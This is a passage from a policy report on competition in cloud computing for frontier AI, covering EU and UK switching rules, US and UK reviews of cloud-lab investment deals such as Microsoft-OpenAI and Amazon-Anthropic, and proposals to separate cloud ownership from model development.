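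Both companies object. Amazon argues that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. The two laws do overlap on data transfers, but the Data Act has no general ban on a provider favouring its own products. Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google, as InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026) reports. Leaving out Google is easy to defend if the aim is to help ordinary cloud customers in Europe, because Google is smaller there, but much harder if the aim is to limit control of AI compute, because Google owns more AI chips than any other company.

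The Commission planned to decide in November 2026 but had not announced a designation by 6 December. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said the designation would go ahead.

### The American investigation of Microsoft

The US has no law like the Data Act, so a federal authority that wants to change licensing terms has to use general antitrust law. In late 2024, under the Biden administration, the FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft's licensing terms and the way it ties its office software to its cloud, much the same conduct that the CMA criticised. The Trump administration continued the investigation, and in early 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands (compulsory requests for documents and answers) to competitors of Microsoft.

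Competitors' evidence matters because the FTC would have to show that the licensing terms shut rivals out. Amazon and Google can supply the wholesale prices they pay and name the customers they lost. But they have an obvious interest in the result, and Microsoft could argue that it has no duty to sell to them cheaply, a defence that worked for AT&T. The FTC might do better by arguing instead that Microsoft uses its power over one product to win customers for another.

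### What it costs to move ten petabytes

For years, Amazon's US list price for egress has started at about 9 cents a gigabyte and fallen to 5 cents for very large volumes. At 5 cents, a customer would pay about $500,000 to move 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes). A large customer could probably negotiate a discount, and since 2024 it could also have asked Amazon to waive the fee if it was leaving. The transfer would take a little over nine days at 100 gigabits a second, and about three months at a tenth of that speed.

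Half a million dollars would stop many businesses from moving. For a frontier lab it is very little. Suppose that a lab rents 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at $2 an hour each:

100,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 = $432 million

The egress fee would add about 0.1 percent to that bill. The fleet in this example is also small. Even xAI used about six times as many chips in December 2025. Anthropic would spend $500,000 in about 18 minutes at the top rate in its contract with SpaceX, which is $15 billion a year.

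Most labs would also have less than 10 petabytes to move urgently. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so moving it would cost $180 at 9 cents a gigabyte. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 60 terabytes of text, which would cost at most $5,400 to move. Video collections could reach many petabytes, but even then the fee would be small compared with the cost of training on them.

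### Whether frontier compute would change hands

OpenAI and Anthropic each already use several suppliers despite egress fees. To switch, a lab needs another supplier with tens of thousands of available chips in one place, and neither the Data Act nor the British commitments provide that.

An AI lab's contract may do more than its data to keep it with a cloud provider. Cloud companies build large clusters for particular customers and want years of guaranteed payments in return. Early termination penalties can therefore deter a lab from switching even after egress fees are gone, as can the exclusivity terms in some investment deals. Labs also face a different kind of incompatibility from other customers, because software tuned for Google's or Amazon's chips has to be reworked for Nvidia's. The European duty to help customers reach functional equivalence was not designed for this problem, and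 a provider could reasonably argue that a different chip is not a shared feature. Microsoft's licensing terms are even less relevant, because large training clusters normally run on Linux, which needs no licence from Microsoft.

One indirect way switching rules could affect frontier compute is through sales. A business that keeps its records on AWS may find it easiest to buy a model through AWS, because the billing and security approvals are already in place. If the Digital Markets Act made it as easy to use a model that runs elsewhere, a smaller lab could win more customers and spend the income on chips. Lower egress fees would do almost nothing to help. A million tokens of text is about 4 megabytes, so the fee for sending it to another cloud is less than a twentieth of a cent, while a leading lab typically charges dollars to process it. Access permissions and a ban on self-preference would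 help more.

The British case on business software could have a similar effect. Microsoft puts its AI assistant, Copilot, into programs that millions of people use at work. The CMA wants businesses to be able to combine Microsoft's programs with other companies' AI, and it mentions Claude Enterprise as one of the products already in use. A rule that gave competing assistants equal access to Word and Teams might be worth more to Anthropic than any change in cloud fees. It would probably help labs that already have a strong product rather than create new labs.

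Easier switching could also indirectly increase concentration in AI compute. The new direct connections from AWS and Azure lead first to Google. If many customers leaving those two clouds chose Google, the cloud market would look more evenly divided, but the largest owner of AI chips would have more revenue to buy more of them. None of the authorities has said how it would weigh this.

Switching rules may also matter less in a market that grows as fast as this one. More than a third of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026 was new since a year earlier. Google could gain market share from Amazon with few customers moving existing work, because companies could place new work with a different provider. The counterargument is that companies often place new work where their data already is, which is roughly what the Commission means when it says that AWS and Azure keep AI demand within their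 ecosystems. The Commission's view is compatible with the change in market shares, since Amazon can keep its existing customers while Google attracts more of the new ones.

These remedies would therefore mostly help ordinary customers, through lower bills and better protection when one cloud fails. They are unlikely to create new frontier labs, so people who fear racing have little reason to oppose them, but they would probably do little to disperse control over frontier training.

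### Slow cases and a fast market

Authorities have needed years for even these mild changes.

| Proceeding | Began | Milestone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | February 2022 (proposal) | End of switching charges, January 2027 | 59 months |
| UK cloud study and investigation | October 2022 | Non-binding commitments, March 2026 | 42 months |
| FTC investigation of Microsoft | Late 2024 | Demands to competitors, early 2026 | over a year |
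| EU gatekeeper cases on AWS and Azure | November 2025 | Duties apply, mid-2027 at the earliest | about 19 months |
| UK case on Microsoft's business software | May 2026 | Decision on status, due by February 2027 | 9 months |

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after Ofcom began its study of the cloud market, which then consisted mostly of storage and ordinary business software. By the time the CMA's board accepted the commitments, that market had become the main source of computing for AI. The inquiry's findings about egress fees were still accurate, but the fees were now a smaller part of the problem.

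The gatekeeper cases are faster, since the Act gives the Commission about a year to investigate and the companies six months to comply, but a year and a half is still long for this industry. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it would reach between five and six times its original size between the Commission opening the cases and the duties taking effect. In that time, a lab could also sign a multi-year contract, train a model on the new chips and start work on the next one.

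Voluntary commitments can save time, and in the UK they produced results within eight months of the final report. However, the companies largely chose what to offer, and Microsoft offered nothing substantial on licensing. General legislation took the longest, but the Data Act's switching rules apply to any company that sells cloud computing in the EU. They therefore cover Google now and would cover SpaceX or CoreWeave if either became important there. A gatekeeper decision about AWS and Azure would leave out all three, and the Commission would need a new investigation to add any that missed the thresholds.

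## Reviewing exclusive and investment deals between AI labs and cloud companies

A frontier lab's contract with its cloud company affects where the lab trains its models more than any egress fee does. In the largest of these contracts, the cloud company is also an investor in the lab. US and UK authorities have closely studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Neither country's authorities ordered changes, but Microsoft has since given up most of its exclusive rights.

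### How the deals work

In the basic deal, a cloud company gives an AI lab money in exchange for shares and a promise to spend on the company's cloud. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. A cloud company can also pay in credits that work only on its own machines, which has nearly the same effect as paying cash with a spending promise attached.

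The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) uses the term "circular spending" for a lab spending a cloud company's investment on that company's services. This makes the investment less risky. If a dollar's worth of compute costs Amazon 60 cents to provide, and a lab spends Amazon's entire $4 billion investment on Amazon's cloud, the stake costs Amazon $2.4 billion. The saving disappears if chips are so scarce that Amazon could have rented the machines to someone else at full price. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner lab ran out of money, it could rent the hardware to others or use it itself.

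Exclusivity can cover the compute a lab buys or the models it sells. An exclusive hosting clause requires the lab to run everything on the investor's cloud, while exclusive resale rights stop other clouds from offering the lab's models to their customers. Microsoft had both with OpenAI. Parity clauses are weaker. One such clause effectively barred a lab from releasing a model through its own API before the partner's cloud had it, or from keeping a substantially better model for its own customers. This keeps the cloud company's customers from getting a worse product, but it also removes an easy way for the lab to win those customers.

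A revenue share pays the investor even while the lab is losing money. OpenAI pays Microsoft a 20 percent share, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

The cloud companies also got knowledge. The contracts gave them, to varying degrees, licences to the labs' models, details of training methods, and revenue figures. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company could work inside the other's teams, and one of the companies called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

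Consultation rights let an investor without votes or a board seat question the lab's managers about major decisions. Amazon had such rights at Anthropic. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* reports that Anthropic also had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. That could discourage other buyers, who might prepare a bid only for Amazon to top it.

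The terms of the three partnerships differed considerably, as public reports and the CMA's decisions show.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Cloud spending promised in return | "billions" | at least $4 billion | at least $3 billion |
| Investor's votes | only on typical investor protections | none | none |
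| Exclusive hosting | yes, until January 2025 | no | no |

Besides money, the labs got discounts on compute, some of them much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. They could also sell their models to businesses that already used the partner's cloud, which is a quick way for a young company to reach large customers.

### What the FTC's staff found

The FTC collected its evidence under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies supplied contracts, strategy papers and other internal documents until September. The staff published their report on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

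The staff named three possible harms. The first was that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed bursts of computing but couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips. These documents are good evidence of a shortage and of a preference for large customers, but weaker evidence that anyone turned startups away to protect a lab, which an antitrust case would need to show. Smaller clouds could also lose a large customer when a lab must buy from its investor.

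The partnerships could also make it harder for the labs themselves to switch cloud providers, for contractual and technical reasons. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still going on 17 months later. A lab that adapts its software to Amazon's chips can use those chips only in Amazon's cloud.

The third harm was that a cloud company could use its partner's confidential information to compete with that partner. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and one of the five companies wrote about the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. This harm is probably the best supported of the three, since the documents show that information flowed and that at least one cloud company meant to use it for its own models. It matters for safety as well as competition,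 because if a cloud company learns from its partner how to build frontier models, the partnership has increased the number of frontier developers.

The FTC staff did not decide whether any of this was illegal, define a market, or estimate the partnerships' effect on competition. They had no evidence from competing labs or smaller clouds. They could not say whether the labs' discounts were unusual, because they had not asked what other large customers paid under private contracts. They also had to hide most company names, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding is about. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chair three days after the report was published, partly dissented, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The report is therefore more useful as a guide to which documents an authority should request than as grounds for an order.

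### Why merger law let the deals pass

The CMA reviewed the same three partnerships under merger law, which allows it to act only if a deal counts as a merger. The deal must bring two businesses under common control, which can take three forms. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect another company's commercial strategy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that strategy, and the highest is a controlling interest. The target's UK turnover also had to exceed £70 million (£100 million since January 2025), or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. If a deal has already gone through, the CMA generally has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

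Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the CMA's size thresholds for review. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and that the two companies did not reach a 25 percent share of supply on any measure the CMA could use, so the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The industry group CCIA (2024) had argued that a 25 percent share was implausible because the CMA itself had counted more than 300 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include Claude. That count is a poor measure of competition at the frontier, where only a few labs have enough compute. The turnover test has a similar weakness, because a lab can be important long before it earns much in the UK.

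In Google's case, the CMA did decide whether the company had influence over Anthropic, and found that it had none. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Google had only non-voting shares and no right to a board seat, and that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The agreements on compute and distribution were not exclusive. However, the CMA nearly missed Google's consultation rights, which were among the terms in a side letter that Google and Anthropic first signed in October 2022. It learned of them 18 months later, while investigating Amazon.

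Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the hardest case. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Within days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The next month the CMA opened an investigation into whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

In March 2025, the CMA found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, which Microsoft accepted. The CMA had seen no reason to investigate in 2019 because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time Microsoft notified it of a much larger investment in early 2023, the time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed, so only an increase to de facto control would have counted as a new merger. The CMA concluded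 that the level of influence had not changed.

The evidence on control was mixed. Microsoft could pressure OpenAI through its supply of compute. In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also made a deal with Apple and found new investors. The CMA decided that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it, since most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. It gave particular weight to a change in January 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI buy some compute elsewhere. It concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI but not control, and stressed that this did not mean the partnership was harmless.

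TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure on the CMA to favour economic growth. The published reasoning is enough to explain the clearance without such pressure. But the CMA blacked out many key passages at the companies' request, so outsiders cannot check how close the case was. Macfarlanes questions why an inquiry mainly about jurisdiction took 15 months, and cites the volume of internal documents and the changes to the deal during the inquiry.

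The CMA has established jurisdiction over one AI deal of this general kind. Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024) explains that when Microsoft hired the core team of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and gained access to its intellectual property, the CMA treated the arrangement as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had little business in the UK. The CMA also found that Microsoft's agreements with Mistral, a French lab, did not make Mistral dependent enough to give Microsoft influence over it.

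American law lets authorities challenge a wider range of deals. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares, unless the buyer holds them solely as an investment. In *United States v. du Pont* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled against a chemical company that had bought 23 percent of General Motors about 40 years earlier, because the stake had helped it win the carmaker's orders for paint and fabrics. A cloud company that supplies a lab it partly owns is in a similar position. An American agency could challenge such a stake years after the purchase, but it would have to prove likely harm to competition, which the FTC's staff did not try to do.

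### How Microsoft's exclusivity ended

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. It gave up that position in three steps.

| Revision | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Freedom to buy new compute elsewhere if Microsoft did not supply it | First refusal on new compute, exclusive hosting of the API, a new spending commitment |
| October 2025 | Freedom to buy compute from anyone and to offer products other than the API on any cloud | A stake of about 27 percent, a promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, exclusive hosting of the API |
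| April 2026 | Freedom to sell every product on any cloud | A non-exclusive licence until 2032, a capped revenue share until 2030, no more revenue-share payments to OpenAI |

The January revision also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity with other partners, mainly for research and training. OpenAI used this permission for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Stargate planned to spend an initial $100 billion on American data centres. OpenAI announced the October terms as part of its conversion into a more conventional company. Six days later, it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for Amazon's compute.

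The original agreement made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, which is hard to define. Under the last revision, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI owes the revenue share regardless of its technological progress. Azure remains OpenAI's main cloud, and CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* reports that new products still appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

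Anthropic never had an exclusive cloud provider, but it has also added suppliers. In November 2025 it promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion in return, and in 2026 it rented SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Exclusivity has declined, but deals that exchange investment for cloud spending have spread to new pairs of companies.

Regulators deserve some credit for Microsoft's first concessions. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the CMA was investigating. The January 2025 revision came six weeks before the CMA's decision and helped Microsoft avoid a finding of control. But Microsoft made its largest concession in April 2026, more than a year after the CMA closed the case. The European Commission was examining Azure by then, which may have had some effect, though it was not proposing to rewrite the OpenAI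 contract.

A shortage of chips explains the January revision better. Microsoft had told investors in July 2024 that it did not have enough AI capacity. A right of first refusal suits a supplier in that position because it can keep as much business as it can handle and let the customer take the rest elsewhere. The shortage is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's later decision to let rival clouds sell OpenAI's models, which removed a reason for businesses to choose Azure.

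Bargaining power probably explains the later revisions. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from new investors, and depended less on Microsoft's money. Microsoft still had rights that OpenAI wanted to change, and it received something valuable each time it gave one up. For example, OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft became more certain, and Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. This explanation is an inference from the terms they exchanged, because no public record of the 2026 negotiations shows how much each side wanted them.

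Microsoft and OpenAI still depend heavily on each other. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue from July to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft is also preparing alternatives, and in July it began replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some app features (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*).

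The looser terms let one of the leading labs use more chips but did not create a new frontier lab. Some of that growth in chip use would have happened on Azure anyway, but an authority that worries about racing should still expect an order against exclusivity to help a well-funded, established lab more than a newcomer.

### What a reviewer can do

An authority with jurisdiction over a new deal can block it, limit the investor's stake, strike out exclusive terms, restrict the flow of information or require the companies to report the deal and any changes to it. It can also combine these measures.

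Blocking a deal is the only option that prevents the lab from becoming dependent on the investor. It makes most sense when the investor already dominates cloud computing and the lab has other sources of money. Without other funding, the lab could be too poor to compete, leaving the market with one fewer rival. The FTC's staff found that cloud companies were by far the largest providers of funding and compute to the labs it studied. A block fails if the companies get the same result without a share purchase, either by signing a long exclusive supply contract or by moving the lab's staff to the investor, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

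A cap on the stake is easy to check, and it reduces the investor's gain from favouring the lab over other customers. But shares were not the main source of influence in the cases the CMA examined. Microsoft's influence came largely from compute and intellectual property. A 20 percent revenue share also rewards an investor for the lab's success much as a shareholding does, so an authority should count revenue shares and convertible debt towards the cap. The cap is too narrow if the lab still asks the investor's permission before it works with a competitor.

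An authority can strike out an exclusivity clause but leave the investment in place, so the lab can look for other suppliers. This would do little for OpenAI, which has already negotiated that freedom, but a smaller lab might not be able to. However, a cloud company may refuse to build a very large cluster for a customer that can leave before paying for the machines. A contract can also drop the word "exclusive" and still require the lab to spend nearly its whole compute budget with the investor. An authority should therefore check the lab's purchases a year or two later. The remedy hasn't worked if almost all of them still come from the investor while other clouds have chips to spare.

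Limits on information sharing directly address the third harm in the FTC's study. They would bar a cloud company from passing a lab's training methods or customer data to its own model team, but would let the investment and the supply of chips continue. They are difficult to enforce because engineers who help a lab run its models inevitably learn how the models work. A total ban on sharing information would also stop the companies from designing chips together or warning each other about security flaws. A narrower rule could keep the support engineers separate from the investor's model developers and require records of who opened which files. Transfers of staff from the support team to the model team would be an early warning that the separation was failing. A sudden improvement in the investor's own models would be weaker evidence, since the investor might have made the same discovery independently.

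A duty to report deals is the cheapest measure, and the other four depend on it. The authority needs the whole agreement, including side letters and convertible debt, before the review period ends. It also needs every later amendment, because Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms at least five times between 2021 and 2026. The duty should apply above a certain value of investment or promised cloud spending, since a test based on the lab's local turnover would have missed Anthropic. Reporting achieves little if the authority lacks the power or the will to act on it. The duty is too narrow, or companies are ignoring it, if the authority still learns of an important term from a newspaper or from its inquiry into another company, as the CMA did with Google's side letter.

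## Separating cloud ownership from model development

Even if an authority struck every restrictive clause from Amazon's contract with Anthropic, Amazon would still sell its own Nova models in competition with its customer. Structural separation would end that conflict by making Amazon choose between owning a cloud business and developing models. The most complete proposal is the September 2025 blueprint that Ramzanali wrote for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It includes a sample bill for Congress, which Ramzanali described to the journalist James Baratta as a "starting point", meant to show that such a law can be written.

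### Where the blueprint draws the line

Cloud companies sell three kinds of service. Infrastructure as a service is the rental of machines, storage and networks. Platform as a service adds tools for running customers' own programs on them. Software as a service is a finished program, such as web-based email. The bill separates infrastructure and platform services from a second group, which consists of AI models, AI applications and finished software. Starting twelve months after becoming law, the bill would bar any company that sells infrastructure or platform services from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business in the second group.

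Under the bill, owning 25 percent of a company's shares counts as control. A beneficial interest requires only access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions, regardless of shareholding. A small stake with consultation rights, like the ones Amazon and Google held in Anthropic, would probably break the rule. Read literally, the definition might also cover a cloud company that owns no shares in a lab, because a lab's main supplier learns a great deal about its plans. The bill would need to exclude ordinary supply.

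The bill also bars anyone from working for both sides at once, whether as a director, an employee or a contractor. That would end the arrangement described in the FTC's study, in which engineers from a cloud company and a lab worked in each other's teams. It would not stop an engineer from leaving the cloud company and immediately joining the lab.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have six months to publish a report describing the common categories of infrastructure and platform products. This is a big job, since Amazon's cloud alone lists 356 products. The ban would take effect even if NIST had not finished, so a slow or unwilling agency could not block it. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the law, and an injured company could sue for three times its losses. But a company might have to guess how a product would be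 classified, such as a database with a built-in AI assistant, and a judge could later disagree.

Other parts of the bill are broader than its purpose requires. It bans a cloud company from owning a business that "utilizes" an AI model, which now includes most large businesses. The bill exempts models that improve the company's own operations, but not if the company offers them to customers. The ban also covers making a model available to others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a marketplace where cloud customers can buy access to models from many developers. Under the bill, Amazon's cloud apparently could not sell Claude there even after Amazon gave up its Anthropic shares. A small lab would lose a quick way to reach business customers. A ban limited to models that the cloud company develops or has a stake in would avoid this.

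### Reasons and precedents

Ramzanali takes the case for separation from Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, written two years before Lina Khan became chair of the FTC. Khan found six reasons why American legislators and regulators had separated industries in the past:

- to remove conflicts of interest
- to stop a company from using protected profits to enter new markets
- to keep essential systems resilient
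- to promote diversity
- to prevent too much power from collecting in one company
- to have a rule that is easy to administer

Conflicts of interest are the most obvious problem in the cloud. The concern about protected profits also applies, since Baratta notes that Amazon's cloud earnings helped pay for its expansion in online shopping. Resilience is a weaker reason for separation, because if a large cloud fails, its customers fail too, whoever owns the models.

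The Hepburn Act, which barred railways from carrying goods they had an interest in, dealt mainly with conflicts of interest. Congress later passed similar limits on railways' ownership of steamboat operators and trucking companies. The Act also shows how much the effect of such a ban depends on its wording. In 1909, in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson*, the Supreme Court decided that owning shares in a coal company did not by itself give a railway the kind of interest the Act prohibited, so railways could keep carrying coal from companies they partly owned. The blueprint's broad definition of beneficial interest would make it much harder to avoid the ban this way.

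Banking offers a longer-lasting precedent. Since 1863 the law has confined national banks to "the business of banking", and a 1956 act restricted what companies that own banks may do. *Banking and Antitrust* (Omarova and Steele, 2024) classes these limits among banking law's controls on monopoly. The think tank ICLE argues that the reasons for them have weakened, because banks now compete across state lines and technology has made it more useful to combine finance with other businesses. Anyone making a similar argument against separation in the cloud would have to show that cloud companies compete strongly enough to protect the labs.

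### Other versions of the line

The blueprint applies to cloud companies of every size because, Ramzanali argues, few small businesses sell cloud infrastructure and new entrants should meet the same standard. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* would instead make only the dominant technology companies divest their clouds, which would become independent companies. Because each company would divest its whole cloud business, nobody would have to decide whether a given product was software or a platform. A dedicated regulator would then supervise the clouds like utilities, with audits, stress tests and a duty to serve customers on fair terms.

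In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, von Thun and Colville propose that Europe impose a duty of fair access and move towards either full or functional separation. Under functional separation, the parent company still owns the cloud, but the cloud operates as a distinct business. This would be less disruptive than full separation, but the parent would still profit if the cloud quietly favoured the parent's models.

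Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from everything built on it and treat computing capacity as a commodity, like electricity. They would let regulators allow one company to both design chips and run a cloud if the combination improved the service. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible separations without choosing among them. One would bar cloud companies from the market for models, another would bar model companies from other AI markets, and a third would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. The third would affect Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The blueprint would not affect those investments unless Nvidia sold cloud services.

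Members of Congress have introduced bills with a similar aim. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that created a conflict of interest. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 would have created an agency to regulate digital platforms and placed a similar ban on dominant ones. Ramzanali expects both would have covered the three large clouds, but only after officials had considered each platform. A third bill, the AMERICA Act of 2023, dealt only with online advertising. None has become law. Deciding case by case lets an authority leave harmless combinations alone but gives companies many chances to delay. The blueprint's fixed deadline avoids that delay, but its rule will sometimes prohibit harmless combinations or allow harmful ones.

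### What each company would have to give up

The table applies the blueprint's line to the companies that matter most for frontier AI.

| Company | What it would have to separate | What it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Cloud from Gemini and its online software | Gemini, its Anthropic shares and the data centres it uses itself, if it gave up the cloud |
| Microsoft | Azure from Copilot, online Office and its own models | Its software, its models and its stake in OpenAI, if it gave up Azure |
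| Amazon | Its cloud from Nova and the Alexa assistant | Nova, Alexa and its Anthropic shares, if it gave up the cloud |
| Meta | Nothing | Its models and all its data centres |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Its compute rental business from the Grok models | Everything, if it stopped renting out compute |
| OpenAI | Nothing | Its models, applications and any data centres it uses itself |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Its models, applications and any data centres it uses itself |

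Google, Microsoft and Amazon could each choose whether to sell its cloud business or its model development business. All three would probably sell the cloud business, because Google has built Gemini into its search engine, Microsoft has built Copilot into Office and Amazon has built AI into Alexa. Separation would be most awkward for Microsoft, because its online Office programs run on Azure and it would become a customer of a separate company.

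The rule would not necessarily force any of them to sell its shares in a lab. If Amazon spun off its cloud business, it would no longer be a cloud provider and could keep its stake in Anthropic. Of the two companies, only the new cloud company would be barred from owning part of a lab. But a spin-off normally gives the new company's shares to the old company's shareholders, so a founder with enough votes to influence both companies would still be breaking the rule.

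The blueprint would unintentionally force Oracle to split, because Oracle sells both cloud infrastructure and business software, even though it has no frontier lab. CoreWeave already looks much like the kind of company the blueprint is meant to produce, provided that it stays out of models and software.

SpaceX is the hardest case, because it rents all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. If that makes SpaceX a cloud provider, it could comply most cheaply with a separation law by ending the rental, as far as the contract allows, and using the chips for Grok. Anthropic, one of the independent labs the law is meant to protect, would then lose compute equal to about a quarter of what it used in December 2025, and a competitor would gain it.

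SpaceX might also argue that the lease isn't cloud computing. The bill uses NIST's definition, under which a cloud gives customers on-demand access to a shared pool of machines. Anthropic does not share Colossus 1 with other customers and presumably cannot return part of it at short notice. If a court agreed, a model developer could rent an entire data centre to a rival without falling under either the separation rule or the neutrality duty. The definition dates from 2011, before anyone built data centres for a single AI lab, so a new law would need its own definition.

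OpenAI and Anthropic would have no cloud business to sell, but they could break the separation rule later. Access to a model does not seem to count as infrastructure or a platform under NIST's definitions, but a service that let customers run their own programs on a lab's machines might. OpenAI would also break the rule if Stargate, its data centre venture, began renting machines to other companies and OpenAI had a say in the venture's strategy.

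### The advantage of building in-house

The bill applies only to companies that offer cloud services to others. A lab that builds data centres for its own use is exempt, however large they are, and Ramzanali names Meta as an example. His reasons for the exemption are that companies of every size run some of their own machines, so a rule covering them all would be unworkable, and that a company with no cloud customers has none to discriminate against.

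Separating cloud ownership from model development addresses the concern about conflicts of interest well, but it does nothing about Khan's concern that one company might gather too much power. For example, it would leave all of Meta's chips under the same management as its models.

The exemption would also reduce the effect on Google. If Google spun off the half of its chips that serves its cloud business and kept the rest for its own products, it would still own about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Meta owned at the end of 2025, and well above what OpenAI was using. Google would have to rent compute for Gemini only if the new cloud company took nearly all the data centres, and the bill has no rule for dividing them. The bill also would not stop Google from building more data centres for itself the next year.

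Over time, the rule could push labs to own their data centres, which it would still allow. A lab that did so could plan its chips, buildings and models together, while a lab that rented could not use a supplier that also built models. Only the richest labs could afford to own their data centres.

The exemption might also reduce the supply of compute for rent. Suppose Meta had a large cluster idle between training runs. If it rented the cluster to a startup, it would become a cloud provider and have to give up either the rental business or its models, so it would leave the chips idle or use them itself. A better draft would let such a company rent out spare capacity under a neutrality duty and require separation only once rentals became a substantial business.

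### What separation might cost

Critics of separation argue that chips, data centres and models work best when one company designs them together. Google, for example, can plan a chip around the next version of Gemini and start building the data centre before the chip exists. Narechania and Sitaraman's answer is to let one company own both chips and the cloud, but that preserves only part of the advantage, because the model team would still be at a different company.

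Some evidence suggests that separate cloud companies and model developers can cooperate. Microsoft designed its Maia 100 chip in partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic trains models on chips that Amazon designs. Both pairs were linked by investment at the time, so neither example shows that companies without such ties would cooperate as well. The blueprint's ban on shared staff includes contractors, which would make cooperation harder than necessary. An exception for joint engineering projects, with records of who saw what information, would make it easier.

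Another objection comes from textbook economics. When two companies with market power sell in sequence, each adds its own mark-up, and customers can end up paying more than they would to a single monopolist. Suppose that a unit of compute costs $20 to provide, that each unit of an AI service needs one unit of compute, and that customers buy 100 − p units of the service at a price of p dollars. A single company that owned both businesses would earn

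(p − 20) × (100 − p)

which is greatest at a price of $60. It would sell 40 units and make $1,600. If the businesses were separate monopolies, the cloud company would charge the lab $60 and the lab would charge customers $80. They would sell only 20 units and make $1,200 between them. Customers and shareholders would both be worse off.

The example assumes that the cloud company is a monopolist. If competition among several clouds lowered the price of compute to $20, the lab would charge $60 again. The real cloud market is somewhere between these two cases, and the large labs can use one company's offer to bargain with another. OpenAI and Anthropic already buy compute from outside companies, so the extra mark-up would fall mainly on Gemini, Nova and Microsoft's own models.

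Suppliers can also avoid the double mark-up by charging a fixed fee plus a low price per unit, which gives the lab no reason to buy less. But the blueprint's neutrality section prohibits discounts for volume or committed spending, and a fixed fee with a low unit price has much the same effect as a volume discount. Congress would need to allow such contracts, as long as the same terms were open to any customer.

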